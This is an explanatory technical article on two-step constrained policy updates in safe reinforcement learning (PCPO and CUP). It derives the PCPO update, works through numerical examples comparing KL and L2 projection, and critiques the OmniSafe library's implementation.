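# Reward step, then projection: PCPO, CUP and other two-step updates in constrained reinforcement learning

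## What problem do two-step constrained updates solve?

Two-step constrained updates are methods for safe reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible while keeping some measure of harm or expense within a limit. Each update first improves the reward while ignoring the limit, then moves the result to the nearest point where the method estimates that the limit holds. The two main examples are PCPO, from *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020), and CUP, from *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022).

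### Reward, cost and the limit

A self-driving car is a convenient example, and one that also comes with OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. The car earns money for each trip it completes, and collisions count against it. At each time step the car is in a state $s$ (its position, speed and surrounding traffic) and takes an action $u$ (steering, throttle, brake). It then receives a reward $R(s,u)$, incurs a cost $C(s,u)$, say 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and moves to a new state, partly by chance. Most papers write $a$ for the action, but in this literature $a$ also stands for the cost gradient, introduced below. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(u|s)$ of each action in each state. The policy is now usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$.

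Later rewards count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives a reward $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$, so that with $\gamma = 0.99$ a fare 100 steps away is worth about 37 per cent of a fare now. The expected discounted reward of a policy is

$$J^R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,u_t)\Big],$$

where the expectation runs over everything that could happen while the policy drives. Putting $C$ in place of $R$ gives the expected discounted cost $J^C(\pi)$.

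A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a decision problem with states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward, a cost and a cost limit $h$. The task is to find the policy that maximises $J^R(\pi)$ subject to $J^C(\pi) \le h$. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to explain the methods. If the problem is finite and its transition probabilities are known, linear programming finds the best policy, as Achiam, Held and colleagues note in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). For a neural network that steers a car through traffic without a known model, the algorithm instead has to improve the policy gradually from samples. The violation of the current policy $\pi_k$ is $b = J^C(\pi_k) - h$, which is positive when the policy breaks the constraint and negative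 when there is slack.

The constraint limits expected cost, so a policy that satisfies it can still incur a large cost in a single episode. Suppose $h = 0.1$ and a car incurs no cost on 99 trips out of 100 and a discounted cost of 10 on the other. Its expected cost is 0.1, which is exactly at the limit. A bound on every episode, or on every state the car enters, requires a different problem formulation.

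### Advantages and surrogates

In each round of training, the current policy drives for a while, and the algorithm uses the data it collects to compute the next policy. This is difficult because the algorithm has to evaluate a candidate policy that has never driven.

The usual tool is the advantage function. Let $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ be the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$, and let $Q_R^{\pi}(s,u)$ be the same quantity when the car first takes action $u$ and follows $\pi$ only afterwards. The advantage is the difference,

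$$A_R^{\pi}(s,u) = Q_R^{\pi}(s,u) - V_R^{\pi}(s).$$

The reward advantage is positive for actions that do better than the policy's average in a given state, and its mean over the policy's actions is zero. The cost advantage $A_C^{\pi}$ has the same definition with cost in place of reward.

Kakade and Langford proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002) that advantages under one policy give the exact performance of any other:

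$$J^R(\pi') = J^R(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi',\,s\sim d^{\pi'}}\Big[\frac{A_R^{\pi}(s,u)}{1-\gamma}\Big].$$

Here $d^{\pi'}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s\,|\,\pi')$ is the discounted share of time spent in state $s$ under $\pi'$. The proof of this performance-difference identity starts with the advantage at step $t$, which on a trip driven under $\pi'$ equals, on average, $R(s_t,u_t) + \gamma V_R^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V_R^{\pi}(s_t)$. Multiplying by $\gamma^t$ and summing over the whole trip cancels all the value terms except $-V_R^{\pi}(s_0)$. This leaves the trip's discounted reward minus the value of its starting state, which has expectation $J^R(\pi') - J^R(\pi)$. The same argument works for cost.

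The identity is exact but useless as a recipe, because the states in it come from $d^{\pi'}$, the states that the new policy would visit. An algorithm would have to run every candidate in order to score it. Yang and colleagues give this as the reason why CUP, like its predecessors, works with a substitute. The standard substitute keeps the new policy's action probabilities but takes the states from the current policy, for which data exist. For cost it reads

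$$\hat J^C(\pi) = J^C(\pi_k) + \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi,\,s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\Big[\frac{A_C^{\pi_k}(s,u)}{1-\gamma}\Big],$$

and the reward version is analogous. Such an estimate is called a surrogate. The recorded actions also come from the old policy, and the algorithm corrects for that by weighting each one by the ratio $\pi(u|s)/\pi_k(u|s)$.

A small invented example shows how the surrogate's error grows with the size of the policy change. Suppose that on each trip the car turns into a crowded street with probability $q$, and once there drives fast with probability $f$. Driving fast in the crowded street has a cost of 1, and nothing else has a cost. Without discounting, the true expected cost is $qf$. The current policy has $q = f = 0.1$, for a cost of 0.01, and a candidate has $q = f = 0.5$, for a cost of 0.25. The surrogate starts from 0.01 and adds $0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$ for turning into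 the street more often, using the old probability of driving fast, and $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$ for driving fast more often, using the old probability of being there. The total is 0.09, roughly a third of the true cost. The missing 0.16 is the product of the two changes, $0.4 \times 0.4$. If the candidate raises each probability only to 0.11, the surrogate gives 0.0120, against a true cost of 0.0121.

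In general, the surrogate and the true quantity have the same value and gradient at the current policy, so as the step gets smaller, the surrogate's error shrinks faster than the step. An algorithm can therefore rely on surrogates as long as it stays close to the policy that produced the data.

### KL divergence and the trust region

"Close" needs a measure. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ over actions is

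$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_u p(u)\log\frac{p(u)}{q(u)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. If a car brakes in some situation with probability 0.50 and a new policy raises this to 0.57, the divergence of the new policy from the old is about 0.0098. If the probability instead rises from 0.01 to 0.08, also seven percentage points, the divergence is about 0.099, roughly ten times as much, because the car now does something it hardly ever did before. To compare whole policies, the algorithm averages the divergence over the states that the current policy visits.

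For small changes of the parameters, the average KL divergence is nearly quadratic:

$$\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^{T}H(\theta-\theta_k).$$

The matrix $H$ is the Fisher matrix. Its entries are second derivatives of the divergence at the current policy, and they measure how strongly each direction in parameter space alters behaviour. If the only parameter is the braking probability $p$, $H$ is $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 at $p = 0.5$ and about 101 at $p = 0.01$. Like the surrogate, the quadratic formula is reliable only near the current policy. It gives a divergence of 0.0098 for the change from 0.50 to 0.57, which is right, and 0.25 for the change from 0.01 to 0.08, which is two and a half times the true value.

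Schulman, Levine and colleagues turned these pieces into an algorithm in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO, 2015). They started from a guarantee that the true reward of a new policy is at least its surrogate reward minus $C$ times the largest KL divergence in any state, where $C = 4\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage. An algorithm that maximises this lower bound can never make the policy worse. But at $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front of $\epsilon$ is 39,600, and the policy barely moves under such a heavy penalty. They therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit $\delta$ on the divergence. A separate limit for every state is impractical, so they limited the average over states. The policies within the limit form the trust region. In all their experiments $\delta$ was 0.01, which is just enough to allow the change from 0.50 to 0.57 above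 if the car makes a change of that size in every state.

The proof does not cover these substitutions, so the support for them is experimental. On a cart-pole balancing task, the only one where limiting the largest divergence was practical, the two versions behaved similarly. On simulated walking and hopping robots, TRPO learned working gaits, while an otherwise similar method with a fixed penalty coefficient did not learn to move forward.

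Write $g$ for the reward gradient, the gradient of the reward surrogate with respect to the parameters. In words, the TRPO step goes as far as the trust region allows in the direction that gains the most surrogate reward per unit of KL divergence. With the surrogate linearised and the divergence in its quadratic form, the problem is to maximise $g^{T}(\theta-\theta_k)$ subject to $\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^{T}H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta$, and the solution is

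$$\theta = \theta_k + \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{T}H^{-1}g}}\;H^{-1}g.$$

The factor $H^{-1}$ shortens the step along directions where small parameter changes alter behaviour a lot, and the square root scales the whole step so that it ends on the edge of the trust region. Computing $H^{-1}$ directly is impractical for large policies. One TRPO policy for Atari games had 33,500 parameters, so its Fisher matrix would have over a billion entries. Instead, the conjugate gradient method, an iterative way of solving linear equations, finds $H^{-1}g$ from products of $H$ with vectors. Schulman and colleagues found ten iterations enough. A line search then checks the step against the actual surrogate and divergence, and shortens it until the surrogate improves and the divergence is within $\delta$. They report that without the line search, an occasional step was large enough to ruin the policy.

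Papers differ on which policy comes first in the divergence. TRPO puts the old policy first, while CPO and PCPO put the new one first. Both orders have the same second-order expansion, so they give the same $H$ and the same step. The guarantee also holds in either order, according to *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which still starts from the TRPO bound.

### Three ways to add the constraint

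TRPO has no notion of cost. The oldest remedy is to charge for it and maximise

$$J^R(\pi) - \nu\,\big(J^C(\pi) - h\big)$$

with a weight $\nu \ge 0$, the multiplier. For any fixed $\nu$ this is an ordinary problem with the reward $R - \nu C$, and every standard algorithm applies. The trouble is the choice of $\nu$. In the car example, OpenAI points out, a fine that stays fixed throughout training may fail if the pay per trip is high enough, because reckless driving then pays. Achiam and colleagues saw how narrow the margin can be. They trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a smaller safe region. With a weight of 1 the robot ran up enormous costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

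The weight can also be learned. After each round the algorithm sets

$$\nu_{k+1} = \max(0,\ \nu_k + \alpha b_k),$$

where $b_k$ is the current violation and $\alpha$ a learning rate, so the price of cost rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while there is slack. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) works on this principle, with a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy. The designer now chooses a limit, which has a meaning outside the algorithm, and no longer has to guess a price. But the multiplier reacts only after the cost has changed. On the running task, Achiam and colleagues watched a learned multiplier keep the robot near the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot worked out how to run and the cost shot up faster than the multiplier could follow. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 in two simpler tasks kept the cost down and could cost a good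 deal of reward. They were testing a rival to their own method, with a constant learning rate, so a better-tuned multiplier might have done better. The lag itself comes with the update rule, and no such rule promises that the policies along the way will respect the limit.

Their own method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), puts the constraint and the trust region into one problem. With $a$ for the cost gradient, the gradient of the cost surrogate, each update solves

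$$\max_{\theta}\ g^{T}(\theta-\theta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad b + a^{T}(\theta-\theta_k)\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^{T}H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta.$$

The cost condition restricts the update to a half-space, the part of parameter space on one side of a flat boundary. CPO maximizes reward within both this half-space and the trust region. The solution also includes a multiplier on the cost gradient, but CPO solves for it afresh at every update, so it does not depend on earlier values and does not lag. If the current policy exceeds the cost limit by too much, the half-space and the trust region do not overlap, so the problem has no solution and CPO must use a separate recovery step.

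The cost gradient $a$ must include the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the identity, because $a^{T}(\theta-\theta_k)$ has to be in the same units as $b$. The reward gradient $g$ can omit it, because the square root in the TRPO step cancels any positive constant multiplying $g$. Achiam and colleagues write the factor explicitly. Yang and colleagues omit it in the PCPO paper, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ their formula, read literally, would understate every change in cost by a factor of 100.

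PCPO splits CPO's joint problem into two steps. It first takes a plain TRPO step to an intermediate policy, which may violate the constraint. It then projects by choosing the policy closest to the intermediate one among those whose surrogate cost is at most $h$. CUP keeps this order but uses different surrogates and avoids the quadratic approximation. According to Yang and colleagues, PCPO has no weight to tune, doesn't need CPO's line search, and recovers efficiently when the current policy already violates the constraint.

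### Projected gradient descent

PCPO is modelled on projected gradient descent, an old method for minimising a function $f$ over a convex set, which is a set that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Each iteration takes a gradient step and, if the result lies outside the set, replaces it with the closest point in the set. Exactly one such point exists when the set is convex and includes its boundary.

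Suppose we minimize $f(x,y) = (x-3)^2 + (y-2)^2$ over the half-plane $x \le 1$ by alternating gradient steps with projections to the closest allowed point. The lowest point of $f$ is $(3,2)$, which violates the constraint. We start at $(0,0)$ with a step size of 0.25. The gradient there is $(-6,-4)$, so the first step leads to $(1.5,\,1)$, which is projected to $(1,1)$. The next step leads to $(2,\,1.5)$, which is projected to $(1,\,1.5)$, and the one after that to $(2,\,1.75)$, which is projected to $(1,\,1.75)$. The projected points approach $(1,2)$, the best point of the half-plane. Each projection cancels the part of the step that crosses the boundary and keeps the part that runs along it. At $(1,2)$ the gradient step still leads outside, to $(2,2)$, and the projection returns it to $(1,2)$. A point that the whole update leaves in place is called a stationary point. For a convex function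 on a convex set, as in this example, a stationary point is always optimal, but this is not guaranteed for a neural network policy.

PCPO replaces the gradient step with the TRPO step and the fixed set with the half-space $b + a^{T}(\theta-\theta_k)\le 0$. This half-space is an estimate of the set of parameters that satisfy $J^C \le h$. The true set may be curved and non-convex, and PCPO estimates a new flat boundary from fresh data at every update. Which point is closest also depends on whether the algorithm measures distance between the parameters of two policies, as in the half-plane example, or between their behaviour, using KL divergence.

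## How does PCPO carry out one update?

PCPO first runs the current policy $\pi_k$ and records a batch of trips. From this batch it estimates the violation $b$, the gradients $g$ and $a$, and the Fisher matrix $H$. It then uses a single formula to compute the next policy's parameters from these four quantities, and discards the data. The intermediate policy can break the constraint without causing a collision, because it exists only inside the formula and the car never runs it.

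### The two exact problems

The reward step finds the policy with the highest surrogate reward inside the trust region:

$$\pi_{k+\frac12} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,u\sim\pi}\big[A_R^{\pi_k}(s,u)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

The bar again marks an average over the states that the current policy visits. The problem is the same as TRPO's, and cost plays no part in it. The projection then finds the policy closest to $\pi_{k+\frac12}$ among those whose surrogate cost is within the limit:

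$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\pi}\ D(\pi,\pi_{k+\frac12})\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,u\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,u)\big]\le h.$$

The distance $D$ is either the average KL divergence or the L2 distance, the straight-line distance between parameter vectors. The projection does not use the reward, so it preserves reward only indirectly, by staying near a policy whose surrogate reward is high.

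The surrogate cost is a weighted sum of the action probabilities $\pi(u|s)$, and the weights depend only on the current policy, so the action probabilities that satisfy the constraint form a convex set. But PCPO searches over the parameters of a neural network, which affect the probabilities nonlinearly, so the parameters that satisfy the constraint may not form a convex set. For a large network, neither the reward step nor the projection can be solved directly.

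### The approximate problems

Yang and colleagues therefore replace both surrogates with linear functions and the KL divergence with its quadratic approximation. Write $\Delta=\theta-\theta_k$ for the change in parameters. The reward step becomes

$$\Delta_{\frac12} = \arg\max_{\Delta}\ g^{T}\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\,\Delta^{T}H\Delta\le\delta,$$

and the projection becomes

$$\Delta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\Delta}\ \tfrac12(\Delta-\Delta_{\frac12})^{T}M(\Delta-\Delta_{\frac12})\quad\text{subject to}\quad b+a^{T}\Delta\le 0.$$

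The projection metric $M$ equals $H$ for KL projection and the identity matrix for L2 projection.

A linear approximation of a curved constraint boundary may be inaccurate. Yang and colleagues argue that it is accurate enough near the current policy when $\delta$ is small. This is reasonable for the reward step, because $\delta$ limits its length. The argument is weaker for the projection, which can move the policy much further than the reward step does if the current policy far exceeds the constraint limit.

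The KL projection involves a further approximation. Its quadratic formula for the distance from the intermediate policy should use the Fisher matrix at that policy, but in their experiments Yang and colleagues reuse the matrix from the reward step to save computation. They justify this by their small trust region, $\delta=10^{-4}$. In the braking example from the previous section, $H$ is about 101 for a car that brakes with probability 0.01. A step with $\delta=10^{-4}$ can raise the probability to about 0.0114, where $H$ is 89. With TRPO's $\delta=0.01$, the step could reach 0.024, where $H$ is only 43, and the old matrix would overstate distances along this parameter considerably.

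### Deriving the formula

Both approximate problems are convex, so the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions identify their solutions. These conditions assign the constraint a nonnegative number called a multiplier. At the solution, the constraint's gradient times the multiplier must cancel the objective's gradient. The solution must also satisfy the constraint, and the multiplier must be zero unless the constraint holds with equality.

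For the reward step, call the multiplier $\mu$. Setting the gradient of $-g^{T}\Delta+\mu(\tfrac12\Delta^{T}H\Delta-\delta)$ to zero gives $\mu H\Delta=g$, or

$$\Delta=\frac1\mu H^{-1}g.$$

If $g$ is not zero, $\mu$ cannot be zero either, so the step ends exactly on the edge of the trust region. Substituting $\Delta$ into $\tfrac12\Delta^{T}H\Delta=\delta$ gives $\mu=\sqrt{g^{T}H^{-1}g/2\delta}$. With $\eta=1/\mu$ for the step size, this is the TRPO step from the previous section:

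$$\Delta_{\frac12}=\eta H^{-1}g,\qquad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{T}H^{-1}g}}.$$

For the projection, call the multiplier $\lambda$. The gradient of $\tfrac12(\Delta-\Delta_{\frac12})^{T}M(\Delta-\Delta_{\frac12})+\lambda(b+a^{T}\Delta)$ vanishes when

$$\Delta=\Delta_{\frac12}-\lambda M^{-1}a.$$

(The published proof has a misprint here, with a plus sign and the wrong iterate, but its final formula is correct.) If the intermediate policy already satisfies $b+a^{T}\Delta_{\frac12}\le0$, then $\lambda=0$ and the projection changes nothing. Otherwise the solution lies on the boundary. Inserting $\Delta$ into $b+a^{T}\Delta=0$ gives

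$$\lambda=\frac{a^{T}\Delta_{\frac12}+b}{a^{T}M^{-1}a}.$$

A maximum with zero covers both cases, and the whole update is

$$\Delta=\eta H^{-1}g-\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\eta\,a^{T}H^{-1}g+b}{a^{T}M^{-1}a}\right)M^{-1}a.$$

The numerator is the violation that the linear model predicts for the intermediate policy. It is the current violation $b$ plus $\eta\,a^{T}H^{-1}g$, the change in cost caused by the reward step. The vector $M^{-1}a$ is the direction in which cost rises fastest per unit of distance, and PCPO moves in the opposite direction. The denominator is how much cost each unit of $\lambda$ removes, so dividing by it makes the correction exactly long enough to reach the boundary.

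The maximum is zero when the predicted violation is zero or negative. That happens when the current policy has enough slack to absorb the rise in cost, or when the reward step lowers cost by at least the current violation. In either case, PCPO makes a plain TRPO update. Like CPO, it computes its multiplier from scratch at each update.

### A worked example

Take a policy with two parameters, exactly at its cost limit, with

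$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix},\quad g=\begin{pmatrix}4\\2\end{pmatrix},\quad a=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad \delta=0.01,\quad b=0.$$

Both parameters raise reward, and both raise cost at the same rate. Changing the second parameter produces a quarter of the KL divergence that an equal change to the first does.

The inverse of $H$ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal, so $H^{-1}g=(4,8)$ and $g^{T}H^{-1}g=32$. The step size is $\eta=\sqrt{0.02/32}=0.025$, and the reward step is $(0.1,\,0.2)$. The second parameter moves further than the first, despite its smaller reward gradient, because changing it uses up less of the trust region. The linearised reward rises by $4\times0.1+2\times0.2=0.8$. The linearised cost rises by 0.3, and since the policy has no slack, the projection has to remove this whole increase.

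With KL projection, $M^{-1}a=H^{-1}a=(1,4)$ and $a^{T}H^{-1}a=5$. The multiplier is $0.3/5=0.06$, the correction subtracts $(0.06,\,0.24)$, and the final change is

$$\Delta=(0.1,\,0.2)-(0.06,\,0.24)=(0.04,\,-0.04).$$

The projection returns the linearised cost to its starting value. The linearised reward is still up by $4\times0.04-2\times0.04=0.08$, a tenth of the reward step's gain. Four fifths of the correction is to the second parameter, which ends below its starting value.

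The reward step takes the policy to a KL divergence of 0.010 from the old policy. The projection then covers 0.009, and the final policy is 0.001 from the old one. The last two distances add up to the first by Pythagoras' theorem, with squared lengths measured by $H$, because the old policy lies on the boundary and the projection meets the boundary at a right angle under $H$.

The same result also follows from subtracting a multiple of the cost gradient from the reward gradient before taking the step. When $M=H$, the reward step and the correction use the same matrix, so the update equals $\eta H^{-1}(g-\nu a)$, where $\nu=\lambda/\eta$ is 2.4 here. The combined gradient $g-\nu a$ is $(1.6,\,-0.4)$, and multiplying it by $\eta H^{-1}$ gives $(0.04,\,-0.04)$ again. L2 projection of the same reward step instead ends at $(-0.05,\,0.05)$, where the linearised reward is lower than before the update.

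### What the missing factor would do

The main text of the PCPO paper omits the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the projection constraint and from $a$, as mentioned earlier, although the inequalities in the proofs contain it. The omission does not simply make the correction 100 times too large or too small at $\gamma=0.99$. If we replace $a$ by $(1-\gamma)a$ everywhere in the formula, most of the factors cancel and the correction becomes

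$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\eta\,a^{T}H^{-1}g+b/(1-\gamma)}{a^{T}M^{-1}a}\right)M^{-1}a.$$

So the effect is the same as multiplying the violation by $1/(1-\gamma)$. This factor doesn't change the result at $b=0$ or in the worked example.

Suppose instead that the policy has a slack of 0.1, so that $b=-0.1$. The reward step still raises cost by 0.3, which puts the intermediate policy 0.2 over the limit. The correct KL projection subtracts $0.04\times(1,4)$ and arrives at $(0.06,\,0.04)$, exactly on the limit. Without the factor, the formula treats the slack as 10, makes no correction, and leaves the policy 0.2 over the limit. If the policy starts 0.1 above the limit, the update without the factor overcorrects. The correct update lowers the linearised cost by 0.1, while the update without the factor tries to lower it by 10, which takes the policy far outside the region where the linear model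 is valid.

A program that followed the printed formula would therefore correct too late when there is slack and far too strongly after a violation. Yang and colleagues trained with $\gamma=0.995$ on their robot tasks, which makes the factor 200, and $\gamma=0.999$ on their traffic tasks, which makes it 1,000. It is unclear from the equations alone whether their program included the factor.

### Avoiding the inverse of H

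The formula needs $H^{-1}g$, and KL projection also needs $H^{-1}a$. The conjugate gradient method, which TRPO also uses, solves $Hx=g$ without inverting $H$. It starts from $x=0$ and moves along $g$ until moving further no longer helps. It then computes the remaining error $g-Hx$ and uses it to choose a new direction that does not undo earlier progress. With $n$ parameters and no rounding error, the method finishes in at most $n$ iterations. In the worked example, the first iteration gives $(4.71,\,2.35)$ and the second gives the exact answer, $(4,8)$.

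Each iteration multiplies $H$ by one vector $v$, which also does not require storing $H$. OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, computes $Hv$ by differentiating the average KL divergence with respect to the parameters, taking the dot product of the result with $v$, and differentiating again. KL projection runs the solver twice per update, once for $g$ and once for $a$. L2 projection runs it only for $g$, because $M^{-1}a = a$ in that case.

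Large networks have thousands of parameters, so in practice the solver stops long before it reaches the exact solution. Yang and colleagues used ten iterations throughout, which was too few on their Grid task. In this task, the policy controls the traffic lights of a simulated road network. It earns reward for high throughput, and lights must stay red for at most seven seconds at a time. TRPO, which ignores the constraint, satisfied it better than PCPO with KL projection did. Yang and colleagues attribute this to an ill-conditioned Fisher matrix, meaning one whose largest eigenvalue is many times its smallest. Conjugate gradients converge slowly when this ratio, called the condition number, is large. On the same task, 20 iterations gave a smaller error in $H^{-1}a$ than ten and satisfied the constraint better. This fits their explanation, but the evidence comes from a single task.

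The standard error bound for the method makes the explanation plausible. With a condition number of 100, the error is at most 27 per cent of its original size after ten iterations and under 4 per cent after 20. With a condition number of 10,000, the bound is too loose to be useful even after 20 iterations.

Whether an inaccurate $H^{-1}a$ breaks the linearised constraint depends on how the program computes the numerator. Suppose that in the worked example the solver for $H^{-1}a$ stops after one iteration, with $p=(1.6,\,1.6)$ instead of $(1,4)$. If the program computes the rise in cost directly from the reward step, it gets $a^{T}\Delta_{\frac12}=0.3$ and removes all of it, though in a worse direction. The result is the L2 projection, because the first iteration always returns a multiple of $a$. OmniSafe instead computes the rise as $\eta\,g^{T}p$, which equals $a^{T}\Delta_{\frac12}$ only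 when the solver has converged. Here it gives 0.24, which leaves the policy 0.06 over the limit.

A common remedy for poor conditioning, also used in OmniSafe, is damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to $H$. Damping helps the solver converge, but it also changes the metric, and with heavy damping KL projection approaches L2 projection. More iterations also help but take longer. A note beside OmniSafe's solver describes this trade-off and then says "probably don't play with this hyperparameter", which is questionable advice for a task like Grid. *KFCPO* (2025), a more recent safe reinforcement learning method, avoids the iterations by approximating the Fisher matrix layer by layer in closed form.

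### Several constraints

A self-driving car may have separate limits for collisions and for harsh braking. Each limit defines its own half-space, and the new policy has to lie in all of them. Yang and colleagues propose alternating projections, in which the algorithm projects the policy onto one half-space, projects the result onto the next, and repeats the cycle as necessary.

Alternating projections lead to a point that satisfies every linearised constraint, if one exists, but not always to the closest such point. With a second constraint in the worked example that allows the first parameter to rise by at most 0.02, the first projection still gives $(0.04,\,-0.04)$. Projecting that onto the new half-space gives $(0.02,\,-0.04)$. The procedure stops there because both constraints are satisfied, but the linearised reward gain is zero. The point closest to the intermediate policy that satisfies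 both constraints is $(0.02,\,-0.02)$, with a gain of 0.04. Solving for both multipliers together would find it, but the optimisation problem would be slightly larger. The tasks in the PCPO paper have one cost limit each, so its experiments do not test alternating projections.

### PCPO in OmniSafe

Many researchers use PCPO through a library. The development version of OmniSafe differs from the paper in several ways. It offers only KL projection, and it computes $p\approx H^{-1}a$ with conjugate gradients, using $p$ both for the direction of the correction and in the denominator.

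OmniSafe also adds a line search, the same one it uses for CPO. The search starts with the full step and multiplies it by 0.8 after each failed attempt. A step passes if it keeps the average KL divergence from the old policy within $\delta$ and does not raise the surrogate cost by more than the current slack, or at all if there is no slack. For PCPO, the search does not check whether the surrogate reward has improved. The code allows 200 attempts for PCPO, compared with 20 for CPO, and leaves the policy unchanged if all of them fail. The search is deliberate, since OmniSafe's documentation page *Second Order Algorithms* lists it as a step of the PCPO update.

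Yang and colleagues present the absence of a line search as an advantage of PCPO. The projection guarantees that the step satisfies the linearised constraint, but testing whether the linear model was accurate requires a check against the actual surrogate. Their evidence on line searches comes from CPO. With $\delta=0.01$, removing CPO's line search made its reward more variable, especially on a task where a simple robot moves in a circle, and CPO learned to satisfy the constraint slightly faster. They conjecture that the search matters less when $\delta$ is smaller, and they ran PCPO at $10^{-4}$. The case for omitting the search is therefore reasonable for very short steps. At $\delta=0.01$ the reward step is ten times as long as at $10^{-4}$, and a check that needs no new driving data seems worthwhile.

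The line search can slow PCPO's recovery from a violation. If the old policy violates the linearised constraint, a step cut to 30 per cent of its length removes only 30 per cent of the predicted violation. Shortening the step causes no violation of the linearised constraint when the old policy already satisfies it, because the half-space is convex.

OmniSafe's handling of units makes such cuts more likely. It sets $b$ to the average cost of an episode minus the limit, but computes the cost gradient from the average advantage per time step, with no factor to convert between them. The effect is like that of the missing $1/(1-\gamma)$, except that the missing factor here is roughly the number of steps in an episode. After a violation, the formula gives a far larger correction than needed, and the line search cuts the step back to the trust region, leaving a step that mostly lowers cost. When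 there is slack, the cost check in the line search has the same mismatch, so it cannot be relied on to catch a correction that comes too late.

The code also appears to contain a programming error. It first solves for $x\approx H^{-1}g$, the direction the reward step needs. It then multiplies $x$ by $H$, stores the result as `H_inv_g`, and uses that as the reward direction. But $Hx$ is approximately $g$, so the reward step becomes $\eta g$ and ignores how strongly each parameter affects behaviour. The library's CPO code uses $x$, as the equations require.

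The correction is still calculated for the proper reward step, so it no longer matches the step the code takes. In the worked example, ignoring damping, the reward step becomes $(0.1,\,0.05)$. The correction is still $(0.06,\,0.24)$, so the update ends at $(0.04,\,-0.19)$ instead of the correct $(0.04,\,-0.04)$. The linearised cost falls by 0.15 although the policy was already within its limit, and the linearised reward falls by 0.22 when it should have risen by 0.08. On the linear and quadratic approximations, the line search would accept this step at the first attempt, because the cost falls and the KL divergence is only about 0.005. Experiments that use this version of the code therefore test a different update from the one that Yang and colleagues published.

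## What changes when the projection uses L2 distance instead of KL divergence?

KL divergence measures the change in a policy's behaviour, while L2 distance measures the change in its parameters, so the two projections can pick different policies as the nearest one that satisfies the constraint. Both versions of PCPO take the same reward step, but the KL projection then moves along $H^{-1}a$ and the L2 projection along $a$. When the reward step crosses the linearised constraint boundary, the two projections return to the boundary at different points, and the L2 point can have a lower reward than the starting policy.

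### Behaviour and parameters

Suppose a policy controls a car by drawing steering and throttle from normal distributions with fixed standard deviations of 1 and 2, and its parameters are the two means. Shifting a mean by $x$ gives a KL divergence of $x^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, so the Fisher matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(1,\tfrac14)$, as in the worked example. The throttle is noisier, so shifting its mean changes the car's behaviour less than an equal shift in steering. KL projection therefore favours adjusting the throttle, while L2 projection weights the two shifts equally.

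L2 distance also depends on units. If the designer measures throttle in units twice as large, the second parameter halves, $H$ becomes the identity matrix, and L2 projection now gives the same policy as KL projection, whose result is the same in both units. The weights of a neural network have no natural units, and some affect behaviour far more than others, so a small L2 distance can correspond to a large change in what the car does.

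### The worked example with L2 projection

In the example, $H=\mathrm{diag}(1,\tfrac14)$, $g=(4,2)$, $a=(1,1)$, $\delta=0.01$ and $b=0$. The reward step is $(0.1,\,0.2)$, which raises the linearised cost by 0.3. For the L2 projection, $M$ is the identity, so $a^{T}M^{-1}a=2$ and the multiplier is $0.3/2=0.15$. The projection subtracts $(0.15,\,0.15)$ from the reward step, giving a final update of $(-0.05,\,0.05)$.

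| | KL projection | L2 projection |
|---|---|---|
| Correction subtracted | (0.06, 0.24) | (0.15, 0.15) |
| Length of the correction in parameters | 0.247 | 0.212 |
| KL divergence of the correction | 0.0090 | 0.0141 |
| Final change | (0.04, −0.04) | (−0.05, 0.05) |
| Change in linearised cost | 0 | 0 |
| Change in linearised reward | +0.08 | −0.10 |

Each correction is the shortest under its own measure. Both updates satisfy the linearised constraint, but L2 projection loses reward.

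For each unit of cost, the first parameter yields 4 units of reward and the second yields 2. A good update at constant cost should therefore raise the first parameter and lower the second. The reward step moves the second parameter twice as far as the first. L2 projection then subtracts the same amount from both, so the first parameter ends up lower and the second higher. KL projection subtracts mostly from the second parameter, which undoes the imbalance from the reward step.

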